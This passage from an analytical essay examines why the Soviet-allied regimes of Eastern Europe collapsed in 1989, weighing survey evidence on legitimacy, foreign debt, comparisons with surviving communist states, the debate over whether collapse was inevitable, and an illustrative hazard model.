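Greater frankness probably explains only a small part of the fall in the Leipzig figures. People living under a dictatorship may give the answer that seems safe, so the figures could have fallen without anyone changing their mind if fear of speaking openly had faded in the late 1980s. But Infratest found that two-thirds of East Germans thought it wise to be careful about what they said in public, both in 1972 and in 1988. The young men who rejected Marxism-Leninism in 1985 also seem to have felt fairly free to give unwelcome answers.

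The levels are much less reliable than the trends. In the mid-1980s half or more of the young people in the Leipzig surveys said they felt strongly attached to East Germany, while Infratest never found more than about 15 per cent of the population firmly committed to it. Part of the gap arises because the Leipzig institute asked about the country, while Infratest looked more at the political system. The rest probably reflects opposite biases, since the young people were answering a state institute and Infratest learned only about East Germans who had Western visitors, often relatives. Infratest's researchers treated their results as broad trends, not exact percentages.

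Official reports could also soften bad news. *Das staatsbürgerliche Bewußtsein der Jugendlichen*, a report by the Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung in Leipzig, drew on a survey of 1,900 young people in the summer of 1988. It concluded that they identified with East Germany as their fatherland, even though the share who felt strongly attached was already falling steeply.

### Consumption, comparison and privilege

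East Germans were most critical of the supply of consumer goods between 1979 and 1983, a period that included the 1982 export drive. The share who thought political conditions had got worse also rose, from 14 per cent in 1975 to 40 per cent in 1980, then fell to 17 per cent in 1987. But young people's attachment to the country was still fairly high in 1983 and collapsed only after 1986, when the export surpluses had nearly disappeared and output was still growing. Complaints about consumer goods increased again in 1989, too late to explain this loss of attachment.

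Comparison with West Germany probably hurt the East German regime's claim to rule more than falling consumption did. Infratest found that East Germans compared their lives with those of West Germans and saw West Germany's lead growing in almost every area. Most thought West Germany offered better social security and more equal opportunities, both of which socialism was supposed to provide. They preferred East Germany for protection from crime and for people's willingness to help one another.

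Contact with the West was also increasing. The share of apprentices who watched West German television every day rose from 38 per cent in 1985 to 57 per cent in 1988. The government also let more people travel, and a quarter of those who went came back with a lower opinion of conditions at home. About a fifth of visitors mentioned drawbacks of West German life, such as unemployment and drugs.

A comparison with Gorbachev's Soviet Union fits the timing of the collapse in attachment better than the comparison with West Germany, which had already been richer for decades. At the end of 1988, 83 per cent of young people in the Leipzig surveys said they liked Gorbachev, as did 90 per cent of the party members surveyed. In the summer of 1989, according to Infratest, 81 per cent of East Germans hoped reforms elsewhere in the bloc would spread to their country, but only 12 per cent saw any sign that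 their own leaders were changing course. The leaders' refusal to reform seems to have turned that hope into hostility.

Expectations also rose. Among apprentices aged 18 and 19, the share who fully agreed that they wanted fashionable clothes and a little luxury rose from 22 per cent in 1975 to 43 per cent in 1985. This supports Vallier's emphasis on expectations, since a government can lose support among consumers who want more even if it gives them no less than before.

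The evidence on inequality is harder to interpret. People without Western money could see what the Intershops sold but could not buy it, and a porter at a state security building earned far more than one at a hospital. But the pay gap between graduates and production workers narrowed from 22 to 15 per cent between 1984 and 1988, which annoyed graduates more than workers. Anger at the leaders' own privileges helped bring down the party in December, but it peaked after the Wall opened, when cases of corruption came to light, so it cannot have started the October protests.

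The link between economic discontent and support for a regime varies. In a May 1990 survey of the European part of the Soviet Union, Duch (1993), in *Tolerating Economic Reform*, found that people who thought the economy had done badly were more favourable to a free market. But *Economic Performance and Regime Legitimacy in Post-Communist Bulgaria* (2004) did not find the expected connection between the economy and support for the country's new democracy, which fits the view that democracies have sources of legitimacy besides economic performance.

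### Przeworski's objection

In the 1980s, the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that a regime lasts as long as people have no organised alternative to it, whether or not they think it legitimate. People who despise the government still go to work if protesting alone would only get them imprisoned. Explaining a regime's survival by its legitimacy is also circular if scholars have inferred that legitimacy from its survival.

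Much of the record supports Przeworski. Dissent's *Stability and Change in Eastern Europe* recalls that in the early years most specialists thought the communist governments were illegitimate and survived only through repression and the threat of Soviet intervention. The governments lasted four decades. By Infratest's figures, from the late 1970s 70 to 80 per cent of East Germans identified only weakly with their state, adapted to it and looked towards West Germany, yet the state was stable for another ten years. Between the early 1980s and 1989, the share of people opposed to the system rose by only about ten percentage points, far too little to explain the crowds of that autumn. Organisation changed much faster. New Forum, an opposition movement founded in September 1989, collected about 200,000 signatures in little more than two months.

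Poland fits less well with the argument that a regime's survival depends on whether there is an organised alternative. Solidarity was as well organised as any alternative in the bloc's history, yet the regime crushed it in 1981 and survived for nearly eight more years. In Czechoslovakia and Romania, the regimes fell even though the opposition was barely organised until the protests began. Poland and Hungary had arguably shown Czechs and Romanians an alternative by then, but if anything people can see on television counts as an organised alternative, no case could disprove the argument.

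Legitimacy and organisation may matter at different stages. While protest is dangerous, a despised government can look as secure as a popular one. Once protest seems safer, the number who join depends on how many had already turned against the government. On this reading, the regimes' failing performance was a precondition of their collapse.

### Loss of belief among officials

A government can survive without its people's belief more easily than without its officials' belief, because it needs officials to carry out its orders. Walder (1994) observes in *The decline of communist power* that, in retrospect, it is easy to identify economic stagnation, eroded commitment to the ideology and a weakened apparatus as causes of the collapse. Conviction had never been universal. According to Infratest, about a third of East German party members in 1970 had joined because they believed in the cause,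 39 per cent to avoid difficulties and 28 per cent in the hope of advantages.

The Leipzig surveys suggest that belief inside the party fell late and fast. Among young party members, 87 per cent identified strongly with the party in 1970 and 81 per cent in 1986, but only 48 per cent did in the spring of 1989. The mass protests had not yet begun, so they cannot have caused the fall.

Some leaders knew that they were losing the young. Aurich, Poßner and Schulz's *Einschaetzung der politischen Lage unter der Jugend der DDR* (1989) drew on the institute's research, and the heads of the official youth organisation gave it to Egon Krenz in early October 1989. Krenz replaced Honecker two weeks later, though he had other reasons to act by then.

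In Poland, the party probably did not want to lose at the Round Table, since it reserved most seats in the lower house for itself and its allies. Alfred Miodowicz, the head of the official trade unions, said that it lost there "because they wanted to lose", but he was a rival of Solidarity and had a grievance about the talks.

Debt may have weakened senior officials' belief in the regime more than the public's. The officials who dealt with Western banks saw figures that nobody else saw, and could tell that the party would be unable to keep its promises. Ordinary Hungarians did not learn the true size of their country's debt until November 1989, so before then it could have shaped their opinion of the regime only through prices and wages.

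Better evidence could help separate these explanations. If popular support based on performance was decisive, protests should have started where living standards had suffered most, after allowing for how dangerous protest was in each place. If Przeworski was right, the number of protesters should have jumped after events that made protest safer, such as the peaceful march in Leipzig on 9 October, with little change in people's opinions just beforehand. If officials' loss of belief mattered most, their private records should show that they refused to use force while they could still have dispersed the crowds. East Germany's records fit the second pattern fairly well. They are less clear about the third, because the size of the Leipzig crowd may alone explain why the security forces held back.

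## Comparing debt and growth with which regimes fell

All six allied regimes fell, including Czechoslovakia's, which had borrowed little, and Romania's, which had just repaid its creditors. The communist governments of Cuba, North Korea and Vietnam had stopped paying Western creditors but stayed in power. Debt was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a communist regime to fall. It may still have made a fall more likely, and by most accounts the more indebted allies fell first. But six states with the same patron are too few and too closely linked to show whether it did.

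### Nine communist regimes

The debt column in the next table gives rough ratios of gross debt in 1989, including short-term loans, to that year's convertible exports. Output figures are approximations based on Angus Maddison's estimates in *The World Economy* (2003). The exceptions are East Germany, whose figures come from Mai, and the three survivors, whose statistics are poorer. "Yes" in the guarantee column means that until the late 1980s the party could expect Soviet troops to keep it in power.

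| | Debt, in years of convertible exports | Output per person in the 1980s | Consumption in the 1980s | Soviet guarantee | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | About 5 | Slightly lower by 1989 | Fell sharply in 1982, then partly recovered | Yes | June–August 1989, by negotiation and election |
| Hungary | About 3 | Up about 1% a year | Nearly flat, with falling real wages | Yes | September 1989 to spring 1990, by negotiation and election |
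| East Germany | About 4 | Up about 2% a year from 1986 | Rose slowly | Yes | November 1989, after mass protest and emigration |
| Bulgaria | About 3 | Almost flat | Rose more and more slowly | Yes | From 10 November 1989, by a change of leader within the party |
| Czechoslovakia | About 1.5 | Up about 1% a year | Rose slowly | Yes | November–December 1989, after mass protest |
| Romania | Under 0.1 | Lower by 1989 | Fell steeply | Doubtful | 22 December 1989, by violent uprising |
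| Cuba | In default from 1986 | Grew until 1985, then stalled | Rose, then collapsed after 1990 | No | Survived |
| North Korea | In default from the mid-1970s | Slow growth at best | Low, with famine in the 1990s | Only against foreign attack | Survived |
| Vietnam | In arrears | Faster growth from 1988 | Very low, but rising by 1989 | No | Survived |

Seven of these regimes had heavy or unpaid debts, and four of them fell. Both regimes with light debts also fell. These proportions are weak evidence about communist governments in general, because Cuba, North Korea and Vietnam were included as contrasts, but they are enough to refute the strong claims.

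Dependence on Soviet protection distinguishes which of the nine regimes fell much better than debt does. But Albania, which is not in the table, fits neither explanation. It left the Warsaw Pact in 1968 and its 1976 constitution banned foreign loans, yet its communists still lost power in 1992.

Wealth does not distinguish the regimes that fell either. Tyson cites estimates of 1983 national product per person ranging from $4,742 in Romania to $9,070 in East Germany. These were the poorest and richest of the six allies, and their regimes fell within seven weeks of each other.

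### Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria

Czechoslovakia is the clearest evidence that a regime could fall without a debt problem. By NATO's measure, its debt service in 1979, excluding principal on short-term loans, took 22 per cent of its earnings from exports to non-communist countries, compared with 92 per cent in Poland. Czechoslovakia also hardly had to cut its imports. According to United Nations estimates reproduced by Tyson, the volume of its imports from East and West combined was 98 per cent of the 1980 level in 1983, compared with 75 per cent in Poland.

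Czechoslovakia's economy was doing comparatively well in the last years of the 1980s. Stevens and Kennan (1992), in *Reform in Eastern Europe and the Developing Country Dimension*, report that growth in those years fell even more than expected everywhere else in the region. Yet a government without a communist majority was sworn in only 23 days after police attacked students in Prague.

Slow growth is harder to rule out as a necessary condition, because all six allies had it. Czechoslovakia had been one of the most industrialized countries in Europe before the war, and its people could see how far it had fallen behind Austria and West Germany.

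The Czechoslovak case also leaves open whether debt was necessary for the 1989 revolutions as a whole. By the time crowds gathered in Prague, Poland had a non-communist prime minister and the Berlin Wall was open. If debt pushed the Polish and Hungarian parties to negotiate, and their example encouraged Czechs and Slovaks, then other countries' debts helped bring down a government that owed little. This is plausible, but it is a much weaker claim than the usual one, and comparing national debts cannot test it.

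Grieveson and colleagues make a similar comparison for trade prices. Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia suffered badly when the prices of their imports rose faster than those of their exports, while Romania held up much better. Since some regimes fell without a severe shock of this kind, they conclude that it cannot be blamed for the end of communism. But the comparison shows only that the shock was not necessary for a regime to fall. It could still have weakened the regimes it hit.

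Bulgaria had a more serious debt problem than Czechoslovakia, but its crisis came late. In 1979 debt service took 38 per cent of its export earnings by NATO's measure, slightly more than in Hungary. Romania's figure was only 22 per cent, yet Romania was rescheduling its debt by 1982 and Bulgaria was not. Bulgaria could resell Soviet oil and earned surpluses in trade with developing countries until 1985. Its import volume rose by 19 per cent between 1980 and 1983, while Romania's fell by 23 per cent.

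Bulgaria then abandoned its years of conservative borrowing, and *The Eastern European external debt situation* (1991) describes a rapid worsening of its external accounts in 1987 and 1988. According to Stevens and Kennan, Bulgarian living standards grew more slowly as soon as output fell short of the plan, whereas Hungary and Poland let wages keep rising and got inflation.

Bulgaria suspended payments on its foreign debt in March 1990, four months after Zhivkov's colleagues removed him. The default therefore can't have caused his fall, though the approaching crisis may have made his colleagues more willing to act. The renamed communist party still won the June 1990 election, during the payments crisis.

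### Romania's repayment

Romania borrowed in the 1970s to build heavy industry, including refineries and petrochemical plants whose capacity exceeded demand. Its gross debt reached $10.2 billion in 1981, although some estimates of the peak are as high as $13 billion. Romania took an IMF loan that year and rescheduled payments in 1982 and 1983. Ceaușescu then set out to repay the entire debt, which no other heavily indebted government of the period attempted.

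The money came from importing less and exporting what Romanians would otherwise have used:

- **Food:** The government rationed bread, milk, cooking oil, sugar and meat from 1981. Romania had been a net importer of food from the West, so import cuts quickly led to shortages.
- **Energy:** In 1982 the price of electricity rose by 30 per cent and that of gas by 150 per cent. Flats went without heating for long periods in winter, and car owners could buy 30 litres of petrol a month.
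- **Public services:** Between 1980 and 1985 the state cut spending on housing by 37 per cent, on health care by 17 per cent, and on education, culture and science by 53 per cent.

According to IMF figures, Romanian living standards had fallen by between 19 and 40 per cent by 1983. The range is wide because the data are poor. Tyson warns that Romanian statistics have many gaps and inconsistencies and probably overstate living standards.

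Romania's cuts went on long after the emergency had passed. In 1987 it reduced its imports from the West by another 30 per cent, according to *The Eastern European external debt situation*. Its debt fell by $3.8 billion between 1981 and 1986, and by the remaining $6.4 billion, nearly two-thirds of the total, between the end of 1986 and the spring of 1989, when only some short-term trade credit was left. In 1988 the surplus it sent abroad equalled 9.5 per cent of its GDP. A new law then banned foreign borrowing.

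Romania did not need most of this last effort to stay solvent. At 8 per cent, interest on a debt of $6.4 billion would have been about $0.5 billion a year. Romania instead repaid an average of $2.8 billion a year in principal, on top of the interest. By 1986 its debt equalled roughly one year's convertible-currency exports, a burden about as manageable as Czechoslovakia's, and it could have used the money spent on principal to import food and replace machinery.

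Ceaușescu fell about nine months after clearing Romania's debt. A regime could evidently fall while owing almost nothing, but debt had still affected Romania. Its people had spent eight years paying it off, rationing continued after the last large repayment, and GDP shrank by 5.8 per cent in 1989 as worn-out equipment failed, though some of that drop may be due to the upheaval of December. Stevens and Kennan note that repayment reduced investment, and that Romania, formerly a food exporter, afterwards needed large amounts of emergency food aid.

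Romania therefore counts as evidence against using the size of a debt to measure the strain it causes. The net payment abroad is a better measure, because a debt can shrink while repaying it puts more strain on the population, and it can grow while a government in default pays nothing. By this measure, Romania had one of the heaviest burdens in the bloc in the late 1980s, and its regime was the last of the six to fall.

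### The regimes that survived

North Korea bought Western factories on credit in the early 1970s and expected to pay for them largely with metal exports. Metal prices fell, and by the middle of the decade it had stopped paying. After the default it could get almost no further Western credit, but the regime did not fall. A far worse crisis followed when trade with the Soviet Union collapsed after 1990. The South Korean central bank estimates that North Korean output shrank every year from 1990 to 1998, by about 30 per cent in all. The famine of the mid-1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people.

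Cuba suspended payments on its hard-currency debt in 1986. Between 1989 and 1993 its imports fell by about three-quarters and its output by about a third. The fall in output was more than twice Poland's in 1981 and lasted longer. The government legalised the use of dollars in 1993, reopened farmers' markets in 1994 and courted foreign tourists, but kept its political monopoly.

These two cases show that default and economic decline were not sufficient to bring down a communist regime, though they may still have raised the risk. It is hard to argue that Hungary's regime fell because the economy grew by only 1 per cent a year when Cuba's survived the loss of a third of the country's output, so the two must have differed in some other way.

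Vietnam is the most instructive contrast because its Communist Party reformed the economy and stayed in power. In the mid-1980s the country was in arrears to foreign creditors, and inflation reached several hundred per cent a year. From 1986 the party gradually dismantled central planning. It returned farming to households in 1988 and freed most prices in 1989. That year Vietnam went from importing rice to being one of the world's largest rice exporters. Growth continued after Soviet aid ended in 1991.

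Eastern European governments could not easily have copied Vietnam's reforms. About seven in ten Vietnamese workers were in farming, so letting them sell their own crops raised output quickly without factory closures. Most of the bloc had moved its spare farm workers into industry decades earlier, and reform there meant layoffs in the big enterprises whose workers the party claimed to represent. Hungary had been reforming since 1968, but Grieveson and colleagues find no strong evidence that this made its economy grow faster.

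### Debt and the order of exits

Debt might predict the order in which the bloc's regimes fell, but it cannot predict which ones fell, because they all did. One way to date each fall is by the event that broke the party's hold on power. The table uses this method, and the resulting order is Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania.

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other:

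R = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of countries and d is the difference between a country's two ranks. The order by debt in 1989 is Poland, East Germany, Hungary and Bulgaria (tied), Czechoslovakia, and Romania. The squared differences add up to 3.5, so R = 1 − 21/210 = 0.9, which is a very close match.

The result depends heavily on the choice of dates. Dating each exit from the day the party formally lost its constitutional leading role, or in Romania from Ceaușescu's flight, gives the order Hungary (October), Czechoslovakia (29 November), East Germany (1 December), Romania (22 December), Poland (29 December) and Bulgaria (January 1990). The squared differences then add up to 42.5, and R drops to −0.2.

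The political dates are better because Poland had a non-communist prime minister for four months before its parliament amended the constitution. Still, the pattern deserves little weight because it disappears under the constitutional dates, which are also a reasonable choice.

Even if the pattern is real, debt may not have caused it. Hungary's relatively liberal politics had won it help from Western lenders, and also made it easier for the party to negotiate in 1989. Poland had an independent church, private farms and a large underground union. Both regimes might have fallen early even with half the debt. East Germany combined heavy gross debt with a rigid leadership, so it would be the best case for separating the effects of debt and politics, but its crisis began when Hungary opened its border.

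### Six allies with one patron

If each of six regimes had an independent one-in-ten chance of falling in a given year, the chance of all six falling that year would be one in a million. If all six instead depended on a single support that had a one-in-ten chance of failing that year, and none could survive without it, the chance would be one in ten. The near-simultaneous collapse is therefore strong evidence of a shared cause or of one collapse setting off the next, so the six falls are not separate confirmations of any economic theory.

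Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

In this formula, c is the correlation between the outcomes of any two cases. If the six countries are independent, c is 0 and the effective sample is six. The effective sample drops to 1.7 if c is 0.5, and to 1.2 if c is 0.8. Nobody can measure c for 1989, but it was surely high, because the six countries had the same patron, the same formula for the price of oil, and the same rise in Western interest rates, and their citizens watched one another's revolutions on television.

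They also traded mostly with each other. Fieleke, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, calculated in 1990 that trade among the bloc countries and Yugoslavia made up 57 per cent of their exports and 65 per cent of their imports in 1988. Shortages in one member soon spread to others, so even their growth rates were not independent evidence.

None of the six regimes fell between the credit squeeze of 1982 and the end of 1988, so financial strain on its own did not bring down an allied government while the Soviet guarantee stood. This record cannot show how much the strain mattered after the guarantee ended, because all six regimes lost it at about the same time.

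### Economic crisis and regime change in larger samples

Studies of many countries avoid some of these problems. Gasiorowski (1995), in *Economic Crisis and Political Regime Change*, followed the 97 largest Third World countries from the 1950s to the end of the 1980s, using event history analysis, which estimates how conditions change the chance of an event at a given time. Recessions made democracies more likely to break down but had no effect on transitions to democracy. Inflation crises made these transitions less likely up to the early 1970s and may have made them more likely in the late 1980s.

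Political trouble also causes recessions, which complicates such studies. Strikes cut production, and investors leave when a government looks shaky. Later researchers addressed this problem by studying income changes that politics could not have caused. Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, used changes in rainfall in 41 sub-Saharan African countries between 1980 and 2004. They estimate that a temporary 1 per cent fall in income raised the probability of a democratic transition by 1.3 percentage points.

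This is a large effect. If a regime has a 2 per cent chance of falling each year, and drought cuts income by 5 per cent in one year of a decade, its chance of falling in that year rises to 8.5 per cent. Its chance of falling over the ten years rises from 18 to 24 per cent, so it would still probably survive.

In *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, Burke and Leigh (2010) found an effect in the same direction in a much wider sample of 154 countries from 1963 to 2007. They used rainfall, temperature and commodity prices to isolate the effect of growth. Faster growth made a move towards democracy less likely in the short run, and contractions caused by bad weather seem to have particularly affected the timing of such moves.

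These studies make it more plausible that an economic shock can help end an authoritarian regime. Their relevance to the bloc is limited, however, because they measure sudden and often temporary losses of income, while most of Eastern Europe had slow growth for fifteen years. Poland in 1981 is a closer match, and the government there responded with martial law. Romania in 1989 is closer still, since output dropped in the year the regime fell. An African farming economy after a drought is also very different from an industrial state with a large police force.

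Research on sovereign debt suggests that an autocrat's fear of losing power influences whether the country repays its debts. *Hungry for Change* (Ballard-Rosa, 2016) analysed 43 countries over fifty years. Autocracies were significantly more likely to be in default if they were more urban and relied more on imported food, while in democracies the relationship was reversed. Ballard-Rosa's explanation is that autocrats would rather lose access to credit than end cheap food and face riots in the cities. Poland fits this explanation well, but Romania, which cut its people's food to repay its creditors, is a clear exception.

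If the autocrats who default are those already under threat, a simple comparison with those who don't would make default look dangerous even where it helped defaulters stay in power. The same problem arises in judging from the Polish case whether default shortened the regime's life.

How a regime came to power may matter more than its debt or growth. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues compared all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and found that those born in violent social revolution were unusually durable, even when their economies performed badly. They argue that early wars and threats left these regimes with united parties, loyal security forces and no rival centres of power. Cuba and Vietnam fit this explanation, as does their contrast with the Soviet Union's six allies in the bloc, most of which owed their governments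 to the Soviet army. North Korea fits less well, because Soviet forces installed its first government too. Revolutionary origins also did not guarantee survival, since the communists of Yugoslavia and Albania won power largely by their own fighting but lost it within about three years of the fall of the Berlin Wall.

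## Whether collapse was likely or only its timing was open

Scholars disagree about whether European communism was bound to collapse, with only the date open, or could have lasted for decades if a few leaders had decided differently. They are often talking about different countries. The arguments for and against inevitability mostly concern the Soviet Union, whereas its allies depended on Soviet protection as well as their own strength. Comparing the six allied regimes cannot show how likely their fall had been beforehand, because all of them fell soon after they lost that protection. A simple model suggests that an ally's collapse within a few years became likely only when its economy was weak and it had lost Soviet protection.

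### Was the Soviet Union doomed?

Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's market reforms in the early 1990s, made the best-known case that collapse was inevitable. In *Collapse of an Empire* (2007), he called the Soviet system "unstable by its very nature" and argued that only the time and manner of its end were in doubt.

In *The Soviet Collapse*, Gaidar explains that the state's grain supply stayed at about 65 million tonnes a year from the 1960s to the late 1980s, while the cities gained some 80 million people. The country had to import grain to cover the shortfall and pay for it in hard currency. Few foreigners wanted Soviet machinery, so the country earned that currency by selling oil, but from the mid-1970s each new well yielded less. In September 1985 Saudi Arabia announced that it would stop defending the oil price, and the price soon collapsed. Gaidar puts the Soviet loss at about $20 billion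 a year.

Soviet leaders could have charged the allies hard currency for oil, cut food imports or cut the arms industry. They expected to lose the Eastern bloc, the cities or the support of regional and industrial elites if they did, so they borrowed instead. In 1989 they tried to assemble a consortium of 300 banks, but only five were willing to join. Only Western governments were left to borrow from, and Gorbachev needed at least $100 billion from them by Gaidar's account. Those governments would not have lent it to a state that had just crushed demonstrations in Warsaw.

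This account persuasively explains why Moscow was short of money, but some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The loss of $20 billion a year is more than three times the hard-currency shortfall the CIA forecast for 1986. The unpaid bills to foreign suppliers and the warnings of famine date from 1990 and 1991, after the allied regimes had fallen. According to Grieveson and colleagues, Gaidar thought that higher oil prices or cheaper loans could have saved the Soviet Union. If so, its collapse depended on world markets as well as on the nature of the system. City Journal's *Collapse of an Empire*, a review of the book, also criticizes Gaidar for treating economic forces as the only cause.

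Vladimir Kontorovich, quoted in Harrison's *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (2002), took nearly the opposite view and blamed the collapse on a few disastrous decisions by a few individuals. He thought the Soviet system might still exist if Gorbachev's predecessor Yuri Andropov had lived longer, or if Gorbachev had been less sure of himself.

The growth figures partly support him. Soviet output per person rose every year from 1986 to 1989, though by only 0.3 per cent in 1987 and 0.7 per cent in 1989. Real incomes then fell by a third in four years. Andropov tightened work discipline in 1983, and effort improved for a few years, so the old methods could still produce some results.

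Gorbachev's reforms did a lot of damage. As Grieveson and colleagues recount, drawing on the historian Vladislav Zubok, a law of 1988 let state enterprises keep their profits. Managers used the money to raise wages, and many stopped making cheap consumer goods in favour of more expensive products. Gorbachev would not free prices, for fear of discrediting his political reforms, so cooperatives bought goods from state enterprises at fixed prices and resold them at market prices. Harrison's figures show the effects:

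| Soviet Union | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in public-sector pay, % | 2.9 | 3.7 | 9.4 |
| Budget deficit, % of spending | 4.6 | 13.1 | 18.6 |
| Price rise needed to end shortages in shops, % | 19 | 23 | 30 |

Kontorovich's argument explains the end of the Soviet Union better than the end of the allied regimes. Soviet output did not begin to collapse until 1990, so its collapse cannot have brought down governments that fell in 1989. The decision that mattered for the allies was Gorbachev's withdrawal of the guarantee. Harrison adds that blaming a few decisions does not explain why they did so much harm or why nobody reversed them.

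According to The Moscow Times, most Western economists had expected the Soviet Union to slow down but survive. Even after the collapse, the political scientist Alexander Dallin thought it might have survived without Gorbachev. Archie Brown, a biographer of Gorbachev, claimed only that the timing and manner of the collapse were not inevitable, a claim Gaidar could have accepted.

### Better policies and narrower choices

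Grieveson and colleagues think the planned economies might have survived if their leaders had avoided mistakes such as the borrowing of the 1970s, the waste of the Soviet oil windfall, the devaluations and Gorbachev's reforms. The windfall is their best example. Between 1972 and 1985, Soviet export prices rose by 57 per cent relative to import prices. Zubok argues that the government spent its oil profits on food and on subsidies for the allies when it could have bought Western technology.

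A government with so much extra income very probably had choices, but several of the mistakes look like products of the system. Poland, Hungary, Romania and East Germany all borrowed more than their exports could support, which suggests a common cause more than four separate errors of judgement. Better policies were also hard to find. Grieveson and colleagues observe that Hungary and Yugoslavia reformed the most and, if anything, did worse economically.

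Asmus and colleagues argue that by the mid-1980s only a reform of the whole system could have saved the allied regimes, and that Moscow would not have permitted one. Gorbachev began to permit it soon afterwards, but he was also withdrawing the protection that would have made it safe for a ruling party to try. The allied regimes therefore had little or no time when they were both free to reform and protected from the consequences.

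The events of 1989 fit Hertle's view that the crisis narrowed East German leaders' choices without fixing the outcome. After Hungary opened its border, they could either begin reforms with uncertain results or seal off Czechoslovakia and Poland as well and suppress the demonstrations. They leaned towards force, and on 3 October they closed the Czechoslovak border to East Germans without visas. They could also replace their leader. Doing so had strengthened the party in 1971, when Honecker took over from Walter Ulbricht, but in 1989 it made the party lose authority faster.

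If East Germany had survived until 1995, one could still say that only the timing of its collapse had been open, so that claim needs some indication of how likely collapse had become.

### Coercion and hidden discontent

Harrison combines long-term trends with leaders' mistakes in a model of a dictator and a producer. The dictator decides whether to monitor output, and the producer decides how hard to work. If the dictator's promises and threats are credible, the system works as long as some reward satisfies both halves of this condition:

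extra output from effort + theft prevented − cost of monitoring > reward > burden of effort − punishment for shirking

Harrison argues that the Soviet system would have ended eventually because coercion was becoming more expensive, but that Gorbachev's mistakes made it end sooner. Products grew harder to check, and sending educated workers to labour camps wasted more of their skills. In an invented example, effort adds 10 to output, and monitoring costs 5 and prevents theft worth 3, so the dictator profits if the reward for work is below 8. The burden of effort is 9 and the punishment for shirking is 4, so workers comply if the reward is above 5. If the cost of monitoring rises to 8 and the punishment falls to 1, the reward has to be below 5 and above 8, which is impossible. Before that point, the system reaches a stage at which the dictator still profits but could not afford to punish a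 mass strike. It then survives on its reputation for brutality until workers strike. Soviet workers did so in the summer of 1989, and the government made concessions instead of punishing them. The evidence that monitoring costs rose is thin, because administrators remained about 2 per cent of public employees. The case therefore rests partly on the growth of party membership, from 3 per cent of adults in the mid-1930s to 9 per cent in the late 1980s.

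In *Now out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran explains why nobody could have predicted the date of the collapse. He argues that East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments, which made those governments look invincible even to people who despised them. Suppose one of ten people will protest alone, a second will join one protester, a third will join two, and so on. All ten end up protesting. If the second person instead needs two protesters, the first protests alone, although opinion has barely changed. No poll could reliably detect such a difference, especially where people guard their answers. Kuran (1989) had already pointed out that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall in 1979, and that his fall surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution. Kuran later looked for people who had predicted the Soviet collapse and, according to The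 New York Review of Books, found only Andrei Amalrik, who had expected a war with China to cause it. But an event can be likely even when its date is hard to predict, like an earthquake on a fault that has built up strain for centuries. The general surprise of 1989 therefore does little to decide between Gaidar and Kontorovich.

### A simple hazard model

Suppose that a regime faces one shock a year, such as a wave of strikes or a revolution next door, and falls if the shock exceeds its capacity to withstand it, C:

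C = E + G

E stands for the regime's own economic and political reserves, including money, loyal officials and people's fear of the police. G is the outside guarantee. Let the size of the shocks follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that small shocks are common and large ones rare. The hazard, or yearly chance of a fall, is then

h = e^(−C)

where e is about 2.718.

In one case, E falls evenly from 4 in year 1 to 1 in year 10, and G stays at 3 until it ends after year 8. In year 8, C is 1.67 + 3 = 4.67 and the hazard is 0.9 per cent. In year 9, C falls to 1.33 and the hazard rises to 26 per cent. The risk over ten years is 1 minus the product of the chances of surviving each year. The table compares this case with three others, in per cent.

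| | Hazard in year 1 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reserves erode, guarantee stays | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Guarantee ends, reserves stay at 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.9 | 26 | 37 | 55 |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured E or G for any of the six allies, and other values would give other risks.

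The risk with both changes is far greater than the sum of the risks with each change alone, because every loss of 3 from C multiplies the hazard by about 20. That increase leaves a tiny hazard small but makes a moderate one large. This follows from the assumption that reserves and protection can substitute for each other. If they guarded against separate dangers, the combined risk would be roughly the sum of the two, about 10 per cent.

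The historical record can only partly test the model. The allied regimes survived the debt crisis of the early 1980s while the guarantee was in place, and all fell after it was withdrawn, which fits the rows for erosion alone and for both changes. The row for withdrawal alone cannot be tested, because no ally lost the guarantee while its economy was strong. The model also treats each regime separately, although in 1989 each regime's collapse was a shock to those that remained.

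### When each position would be right

Gaidar's view would be right if reserves kept falling. If E keeps falling at the same rate after year 10, with the guarantee still in place, the cumulative risk passes 50 per cent in year 17. In year 22 C reaches zero and the regime is certain to fall, if it has not already. By then E is well below zero, so the regime needs outside help to get through even a quiet year.

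Kontorovich would be right if reserves levelled off. With E steady at 1 and G at 3, the hazard stays at 1.8 per cent a year, and a regime that has survived ten years has an even chance of lasting nearly four more decades. The Soviet Union had no protector, so its G was zero and its survival depended on its own large reserves. A leader could use up those reserves very quickly by weakening the police, the party and the planning system within a few years.

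Grieveson and colleagues suggest that better policies might have kept E near 4. If so, the ten-year risk of collapse would have been only 4 per cent, even after the loss of the guarantee. Hertle's position describes the years just after the guarantee ends. In the model, a regime at that point has a 74 per cent chance of surviving the first year. If E then stays at 1, the risk of a fall within five years is 88 per cent, so collapse is very likely, but its date still depends on events.

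The disagreement between Gaidar and Kontorovich therefore depends largely on whether reserves were still shrinking in the late 1980s. Reserves (E) could shrink even while output grew slowly, because they include loyalty and access to credit as well as output. In Poland and Hungary, debt was rising and wages were under pressure, and in East Germany, young people's attachment to the state collapsed after 1986, so E was probably still falling in all three countries. The Soviet case is less clear, because the government's reforms were using up reserves at the same time as any longer-term decline.

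### Three counterfactuals

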